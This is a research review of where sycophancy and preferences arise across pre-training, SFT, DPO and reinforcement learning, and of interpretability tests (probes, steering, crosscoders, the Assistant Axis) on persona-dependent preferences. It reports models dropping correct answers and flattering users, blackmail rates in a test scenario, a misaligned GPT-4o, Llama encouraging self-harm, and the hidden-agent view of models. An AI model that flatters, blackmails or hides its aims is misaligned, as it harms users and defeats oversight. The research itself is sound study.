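Researchers have measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them, at many stages of the same models, which makes it useful for finding which stage sets a preference. Many people blame it on training from human preferences, since raters often like replies that agree with them. Two studies tested this explanation on OLMo 3 7B, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage, and came to opposite conclusions. The first three rows below come from *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), and the last comes from *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026).

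| OLMo 3 7B | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RL with verifiable rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drops a correct answer in mathematics or medicine | 78% | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 80% | 82% | 94% |
| Flatters or indulges a user seeking advice | 53% | 84% | 88% | 87% |
| Drops a correct answer to an exam question | – | 12% | 32% | about the same |

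Yang and colleagues also tested Tülu 3 and a smaller model, SmolLM3. In all nine combinations of model and test, the score after SFT was at least 92% of the score after preference training. They conclude that preference training is not the main cause. On Blank and colleagues' test, OLMo 3 scored 12 after SFT and 32 after preference training, a ratio of 38%.

Part of the gap comes from the kind of pressure each study applied. Blank and colleagues challenged models with prompts such as "Are you sure?", which give no argument, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study had first answered correctly. Yang and colleagues' rebuttals escalated to justifications and citations. These already moved the SFT model most of the time, so they could hide a change that weaker challenges can reveal.

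The studies agree more on direction. On tests of whether a model drops a correct answer, both found that DPO made OLMo 3 more sycophantic and Tülu 3 less sycophantic. Blank and colleagues can largely explain the difference by which "teacher" models wrote the replies used in training. In half of OLMo 3's comparisons, the preferred reply always came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model gives in to users 22.5 times as often. Training on these pairs alone increased how often the trained model gave in, to 35%, and swapping the labels lowered the rate to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. Tülu 3's pairs came from a large pool of models. When the researchers regenerated them with the two Qwen models, DPO more than doubled Tülu 3's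 rate.

Hardly anything in these pairs looks sycophantic. About 6% of both the better and the worse replies agreed with a stance in the prompt, and only 4% of the examples had more than one turn. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs did not fix the problem. (Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* describes similar failures with SFT data.) This weakens Bhatia and colleagues' explanation of why values remain stable, because training on two replies can shift the model even when they show no visible difference in values.

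SFT on only the better replies produced less than half of DPO's increase, so the contrast between better and worse replies matters. But this increase is not evidence for reinforcement, because it came from basic DPO. The best evidence for reinforcement in the table is the 12-point rise in siding with users' opinions during the last stage. Blank and colleagues saw no such rise on exam questions, and nobody has explained why automatically checked rewards would make a model more agreeable about politics or philosophy.

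### A steady pattern

In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) studied 741 checkpoints of 30 models, measuring how often each gives in to a user separately from which questions it gives in on. The two measures can differ, since two models can each give in on 30% of questions without sharing any of those questions. Huang and Cai showed each checkpoint a short moral story, wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, and had the user disagree. Because models often drop a verdict for no reason, they also ran a version in which the user made a neutral remark, and subtracted how often models dropped the verdict in that version.

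The average extra chance of giving in was usually high before post-training began. In OLMo 3 7B, it rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps late in pre-training, when developers added instruction-style text. In Apertus 8B, it stayed low until SFT raised it from 10 to 27 points. Later training raised it in some cases and lowered it in others. OLMo 3's Instruct version gave in less than its base model on moral stories but more on factual claims.

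The pattern formed later. Huang and Cai scored how much an earlier checkpoint's pattern improves predictions of the finished model's pattern, beyond what can be predicted from its answers without pressure. A score of 0 means no improvement and 1 means perfect prediction. The SFT checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B scored 0.53 for the Instruct version and 0.89 for the Think version, which reasons before answering. The DPO checkpoints scored 0.92 and 0.91, and reinforcement learning afterwards changed little. In OLMo 2 32B, though, most of the pattern appeared during reinforcement learning.

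OLMo's developers also released five RL-Zero models, which they trained directly from the base model with reward, without SFT or DPO. These models come closest to showing what reward does alone. The table gives the base model's score for each finished model when the conversation is a plain transcript and when it uses the chat format.

| Trained from the OLMo 3 7B base | Plain transcript | Chat format |
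| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruct (SFT, DPO, then RL) | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Think (SFT, DPO, then RL) | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Reward only: mathematics | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Reward only: code | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Reward only: general | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Reward only: mixture | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Reward only: following instructions | 0.33 | 0.05 |

Rewarding the model for mathematics left the base model's pattern largely intact, while the full training recipe replaced it. There was little reason for the mathematics reward to change the pattern, because getting a sum right has nothing to do with whether to side with a user about a moral story. Rewarding the model for following instructions, which is closer to the subject, changed the pattern far more, almost as much as the full recipe in chat format. Reward alone can therefore substantially change a disposition. The comparison doesn't show whether reward does this better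 than imitation, because the amount and content of training also differed.

Models that share a base also ended up with different patterns, which supports the same conclusion more firmly than the noisy comparison of Llama and Hermes did. In one story, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. An opposing opinion raised Hermes 3's chance of dropping its verdict from 12% to 94%, and raised the chance for Meta's own Llama model from 49% to 60%.

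### Firm choices

The grafting experiments in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* look at consistency from another side. Researchers often give a model a new belief or habit by training it to predict artificial documents that describe it. They can do this to the finished model. Alternatively, they can train the base model on the documents, record how its weights changed, and add the same change to the finished model, which is called grafting:

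θ_grafted = θ_finished + (θ_base after documents − θ_base)

The study measured decisiveness, the average of |2P − 1| over pairs of outcomes, where P is the fitted probability of preferring one to the other. A 62% preference for tea scores 0.24, and a 50% preference scores zero.

| Decisiveness (× 100) | Unmodified | Documents after post-training | Grafted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 65 | 33 | 45 |
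| Llama 3.3 70B | 85 | 42 | 73 |
| OLMo 3 32B Instruct | 61 | 32–44 | 63 |

For OLMo, the middle column covers weight changes learned at the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints, all added to the final model. All three did damage, unlike the change learned before post-training. Adding such changes to the SFT checkpoint itself caused similar losses. Whatever makes the choices firm, and is so easy to disturb, was therefore already there before DPO and reinforcement learning.

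However, decisiveness differs slightly from having a single ranking. Lowering the tea model's temperature to 0.32 would raise its score from 0.24 to 0.64 without changing what it ranks first. The measure also depends heavily on how much post-training a model has had. Qwen3-14B's base model scored only 18 after the researchers' own post-training on 200,000 examples, compared with 65 for Qwen's release. Qwen's post-training was far larger, so the gap could come from more imitation, other methods or both.

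Imitation can teach consistent choice as a skill. In *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), researchers gave models a set of utilities to apply. After SFT on worked examples, the larger models misapplied them on fewer than 2% of problems framed in familiar ways. SFT also reduced how much the payoffs distorted the models' beliefs, which is the kind of distortion the coin-flip test is meant to detect.

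### Holding in new situations

Liu and colleagues tested whether opinions carried over to survey questions that the training had not covered. They did, though the shift was smaller and leveled off once one group supplied more than about 70% of the answers. The researchers also tried to overturn the opinions. These are the results for Llama models that ended up siding with Democrats after two stages, as the share of such answers that flipped:

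| Preference after the first stage (SFT) | Prompt orders the opposite answer | Weight changes from the last stage scaled down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democratic | 14% | 1% |
| Neutral | 39% | 13% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% |

The prompt most often changed the answers of models that had started out neutral. It mostly failed to change the answers of models that had started with a clear opinion either way, even if later training had reversed that opinion. Reversed opinions were easy to undo by changing the weights, however. Two models with the same average answer can therefore differ greatly in how easily that answer changes, and the first round of SFT affected their resistance to prompts more than the later training method did.

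Values learned before post-training don't always last. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* retested a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model that Cho and colleagues had trained, late in pre-training, on documents about good values. Before SFT, the model never used blackmail in a test scenario, while a comparison model did 19% of the time. After SFT the rates were 31.5% and 37%, and after reinforcement learning they were 32.5% and 45%. SFT removed most of the benefit, and reinforcement learning barely changed the first model's rate. Grafting the same values onto the finished model reduced its blackmail rate to 0.2%.

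Training on values earlier or adding demonstrations may help them generalize. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) put values into the training text from the first token, and the resulting models made better choices in moral dilemmas they had never seen. In Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents and then on example conversations to give it new traits, and the traits held in unfamiliar settings. Both methods work by imitation, so a disposition can generalize without any reward for it.

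### Where the examples came from

Crediting SFT is complicated because much of the text it uses comes from models that had already been through reward training. The replies in WildChat, for instance, came from GPT-3.5. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that preference training could have shaped their SFT data. Liu and colleagues found that a model's leanings can easily spread this way, even through answers to tasks such as grade-school mathematics. Small models trained only on a larger model's answers to such tasks picked up some of its political, educational or religious leaning in every comparison.

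Stage-by-stage studies therefore show when a preference enters a particular model, which may be long after it first arose in another. A defender of the creation view can say that reward created the preference in the teacher and SFT copied it to the student. But the student has the preference without having learned from the outcomes of its own outputs. The defender must either accept that imitation can produce a chooser, at least when the model being imitated is one, or agree with Butlin that the student, however firmly it chooses, is not an agent.

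## What changes inside the network, and whether one set of preferences lies behind every character

If a model always picks tea, its answers alone don't show whether the preference is its own. Researchers with access to a model's internals can check what post-training changed there and look for preferences that stay the same when the model plays a different character.

### Probes, steering and features

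As a network processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. In Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, each list has 5,376 numbers.

A linear probe is a formula that estimates something from these numbers, such as how strongly the model favors an option. It multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights that give the best predictions. Suppose a layer has only two numbers and the probe's weights are 3 and −1. If a prompt about tea produces the activations (2, 1), the probe's score is 3 × 2 − 1 = 5. If a prompt about coffee produces (1, 2), the score is 1.

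The weights also define a direction. Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the network runs. Adding half of (3, −1) to the coffee activations gives (2.5, 1.5), which raises the score from 1 to 6. A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so researchers steer to find out whether the direction can affect what the model does.

When researchers don't know what to look for, they can train a separate program to break each activation down into a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a learned feature. One feature might be active on text about tea, and another on sarcastic remarks.

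### What survives from the base model

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three post-trained models to play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and averaged each model's activations over its replies in each role. The roles varied most along a scale from dramatic or fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators, analysts and consultants. The models' default voice was close to the professional end. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the average activations for this default voice minus the average for the roles.

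To see whether this structure existed before post-training, they ran the post-trained Gemma 2 27B's replies through the base version. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The three main directions along which roles differed had similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 across the two versions. For each individual role, the similarity was above 0.99.

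The base model only read these replies, so the comparison shows that it tells the characters apart in much the same way, but doesn't show that it would write like them. In a steering experiment, Lu and colleagues took the axis from post-trained models and applied it to two base models as they continued phrases such as "My job is to". When steered toward the Assistant, the models described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The direction already represented helpful people in the base models, and its association with being an AI seems to have come later.

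The selection view predicts this result. But the axis measures how much a character resembles the Assistant, and characters at the same distance from the Assistant can want very different things. Angels and demons, for example, are about equally far from it, yet models that had been playing a demon gave more harmful replies. The Assistant's place among the characters could therefore date from pretraining even if later training created some of its preferences.

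Many individual features carry over too. Marks and colleagues report that dictionaries trained on a base model usually work well on its post-trained version. They also cite a study of a GPT-4o model that training had made broadly misaligned, in which the feature that most strongly controlled the bad behavior was also active on quotes from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. They warn, however, that features learned in pre-training may be easier to interpret than those learned later, which would lead researchers to overcount the older features.

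### What is new

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compares the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B to look for features that only the post-trained model has. It uses a crosscoder, a program that learns one dictionary of features for both models but gives each feature a separate direction in each model. If the length of a feature's direction in the base model shrinks to zero, the feature appears to be new.

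An earlier version of this method overestimated how much was new. It penalized the size of every direction, which could shrink a weak direction in the base model to zero even though the base model used the feature. It labeled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most of those labels failed a closer check. A crosscoder without that penalty largely avoided the problem.

Marks and colleagues estimate that under 1% of the features in this experiment are specific to the post-trained model. Several of these new features concern refusal, and others respond to false statements by the user. One is active on questions about the model's own experiences, emotions and preferences. It responded more than three times as strongly to a user asking when the model was scared as to one asking when people are scared. About 40% of the new features are active mainly on the markers that separate the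 user's messages from the model's.

Even such a small share of new features can have a large effect, so the share alone is weak evidence against the creation view. Minder and colleagues took activations from the middle of the base model, added some of the new features, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured how far the output was from the chat model's normal output. For the early tokens of a reply, where the two models differ most, 1,588 of the most chat-specific features closed half of the gap. The next 1,588 closed only 6%. Because the later layers always came from the chat model, the experiment doesn't show that these features would turn a base model into an assistant.

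The features are not clear evidence for the creation view either. A feature that is active when someone asks about the model's preferences helps the network recognize the question, but it doesn't rank options such as tea and coffee. The crosscoder also can't distinguish a feature that post-training created from an old one that has become active in new situations. The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so even a new feature might have come from imitation rather than reinforcement learning. To test the creation view, researchers need to find whatever ranks the options and check whether the base model has it.

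### A direction that predicts and controls choices

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for a ranking of this kind in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. Butlin, whose work on agency supports the creation view, is a co-author. The researchers had post-trained versions of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B repeatedly choose which of two tasks to carry out, drawn from a set of 6,000 that included real chatbot requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They calculated a utility for each task from these choices, as Mazeika and colleagues had done for outcomes. They then trained a probe to predict these utilities from the activations at the end of the user's message, before the model replied.

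The researchers wanted to know whether the probe had found an evaluation or just a description. A network can represent ice cream as cold, which describes it, or as good, which evaluates it. A probe that picked up only descriptions might still predict choices well, for instance by recognizing harmful requests. To check, they trained a second probe on a text encoder, a model that represents what a text is about. This probe predicted the choices less well than the probes on Gemma and Qwen.

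They also kept the task the same and changed what the model was supposed to like. When a prompt told the model that it adored or hated cheese, changes in the probe's scores for tasks about cheese correlated with changes in the model's choices at about 0.95. Changing one sentence in a ten-sentence biography usually moved the matching task to the top of a list of 50.

One test used 500 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic. The researchers added a compliant reply to each request and read the probe at the end of the reply. With Gemma in its default role, the probe scored the harmless versions 4.52 points higher on average. When a prompt told Gemma to be Damien Kross, a man who enjoys cruelty, the probe scored the harmful versions 1.15 points higher. The text encoder still scored the harmless versions higher, but by a smaller margin. So the same direction represented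 harmless tasks as good for the Assistant and harmful tasks as good for Kross.

To steer Gemma, the researchers added the probe's direction to the activations at the tokens describing one task and subtracted it at the tokens describing the other. At a strength of 6% of the activations' average size, Gemma chose the boosted task about 99% of the time. When the researchers reversed the signs, it chose that same task about 1% of the time. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The researchers chose the 6% limit after seeing the results, so the exact percentages are exploratory, but the effect is large.

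Qwen gave a different picture:

| Test | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation of probe scores with utilities, new tasks | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| The same, for topics left out of training | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Matching task ranked first after a one-sentence change | 36 of 40 | 26 of 28 |
| Scores for harmful and harmless tasks under the evil persona | Reversed | Gap shrank without reversing |
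| Change in choices from steering | 94 points | 6 points |

The probe predicted Qwen's choices even better than Gemma's, but steering barely affected them. The steering trial used only ten pairs of tasks, and much stronger pushes did not help. Qwen sends each token through only some of its parts, which may make it harder to steer. Even in Gemma, the reversal was clean only at the end of the reply, while at the end of the user's message the gap shrank but did not reverse.

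Gemma does not seem to need the direction to make choices. When Gilg and colleagues erased it from the activations, 98% to 99% of choices stayed the same, and erasing a random direction changed more of them. The choice probably depends on many directions. With the probe, the researchers found one way to control Gemma's choices but did not locate its preferences.

Still, the direction works across very different subjects. After the researchers removed it, new probes could predict choices on the topics they were trained on, but no longer on other topics. Gemma therefore seems to place poems, proofs and threats on something like a common scale, which makes it less like Radioman, with his isolated urge. This does not show that Gemma revises its aims when they conflict, as Butlin's conditions for desire require, or that it would work harder for something high on the scale.

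### The same scale in different characters

Gilg and colleagues also prompted Gemma to adopt six other personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and Kross, and measured each one's preferences separately. The probe trained on the Assistant predicted every persona's preferences better than the Assistant's own preferences did. For Kross, the Assistant's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the persona's measured preferences, while the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.24. This is weak, but a probe that tracked only the Assistant's preferences could not have produced it.

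Steering carried over across personas better than prediction did. In the six personas, steering with the same direction moved how often the boosted task was chosen from about 5% to about 95%. It could even make Kross choose helpful tasks, so it was not just making Gemma follow the persona prompt more closely. In open conversation, however, steering made Kross more cruel but not the Assistant, so the direction's effect depends on which persona is speaking.

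This could mean that each character has its own preferences, which the network represents with some of the same machinery, or that one underlying set of preferences influences every character's choices. In the second case, when a probe trained on one character is applied to another, its errors should lean toward the underlying set. The researchers removed from the probe's predictions everything that the second character's real preferences explained. The remainder had a correlation of 0.67 with the training character's preferences and 0.29 with the Assistant's. After they also removed the training character's influence, the remainder most resembled the mathematician's preferences. The Assistant's came next, about level with those of two other personas. The researchers found no preferences common to every character.

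The test could detect hidden preferences only if they resembled those of the Assistant or one of the six personas. It would also have missed preferences about matters that the tasks never raised, such as being shut down.

Characters that training builds into the weights may be more separate than prompted ones. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to turn Qwen into a sadist. The probe trained on the ordinary Assistant correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and a probe trained on the sadist correlated at 0.05 with the Assistant's. Between Gemma's prompted personas, the correlations were typically 0.4 to 0.7. Training may therefore have created a partly new way of representing preferences in the sadist, though through imitation rather than reward. But this comparison is between two different models, Qwen and Gemma, and in a smaller Llama model the Assistant's probe did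 carry over to eleven characters that other researchers had trained into the weights.

Gilg and colleagues probed only post-trained models, so their experiments can't show whether post-training created the direction. A base model could plausibly have something similar, because to continue a story about David and the job he secretly wants, it needs to represent which outcomes are good for David. A skilled author of characters would use a scale that changes with the speaker, so the direction may represent characters' preferences without reflecting any of the network's own.

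Researchers could test this the way Lu and colleagues tested the Assistant Axis. They could run the same prompts through the base version of Gemma and apply the probe to its activations. If the probe's scores still changed with the persona, and steering changed which task a character in a story chose, that would strongly support the selection view. If the base model had no such scale, post-training would have added something close to what the creation view describes. Comparing checkpoints after SFT and after reinforcement learning could then show which of the two added it.

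### A hidden agent, a router or a simulator

Marks and colleagues describe three accounts of what produces the Assistant. In the first, the network is an agent with its own aims and wears the Assistant as a mask. Those aims need not resemble a person's, and people who hold this view often draw the network as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction. At the other extreme, the network is a neutral simulator of the kind Janus described, and all the aims belong to the characters it simulates.

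An intermediate possibility is that the network contains a router, a simple mechanism that decides which character to play. Suppose developers reward a model for keeping users talking. The network might learn to switch characters until one holds the user's attention, although none of the characters cares about that. Reward would then have created an aim that belongs to the router, and studying any single character would not reveal it.

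The pictures differ most clearly in what they imply about plain text. A hidden agent should keep its aims even when no user or Assistant is present. But in Marks and colleagues' experience, post-trained models usually continue plain text much as base models do. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the markers of a conversation, it continued with lines of computer formatting instead of a poem, as if the sentence had come from a file that mixes code and text. A hidden agent could in theory imitate a base model whenever nothing was at stake, but then the way a model continues plain text could never be evidence against the existence of one.

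The simulator view predicts the cat result, but not the bias in the coin-flip test or the refusal to continue the anthrax document. Its defenders can say that the Assistant's traits leak into other text or, as Marks and colleagues also suggest, that the network has a filter that blocks certain content. In either case the aims would still belong to the characters, but defenders would have to admit that the network no longer only predicts.

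Evidence about the router comes from long conversations. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users and tracked where the replies fell on the Assistant Axis. Conversations about code kept the tested models close to the Assistant, while emotional conversations and discussions of the model's own nature moved them away. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis.

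Something in the network therefore selects a character to suit the message, but a simulator would do this too, since different scenes need different speakers. A router should select the characters that earned reward. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, however, Llama 3.3 70B drifted into the role of a romantic companion and encouraged thoughts of self-harm, behavior its developers had no reason to reward. A router that works badly in unfamiliar situations could still have selected this character.

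| Picture | What it predicts | What strains it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden agent | The same aims behind every character and in plain text | Ordinary continuations of plain text, and no common preferences in the tests by Gilg and colleagues |
| Router | Recognizable characters, with switches that serve an aim learned from reward | Drift toward characters that nobody had reason to reward |
| Neutral simulator | Aims that belong only to characters, and ordinary prediction everywhere else | The coin flip, the anthrax document and features found only after post-training |

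The evidence from Gemma's personas counts mainly against a hidden agent with preferences like the Assistant's. The creation view does not require such an agent, because reward might give the Assistant new preferences without changing the network's other characters.
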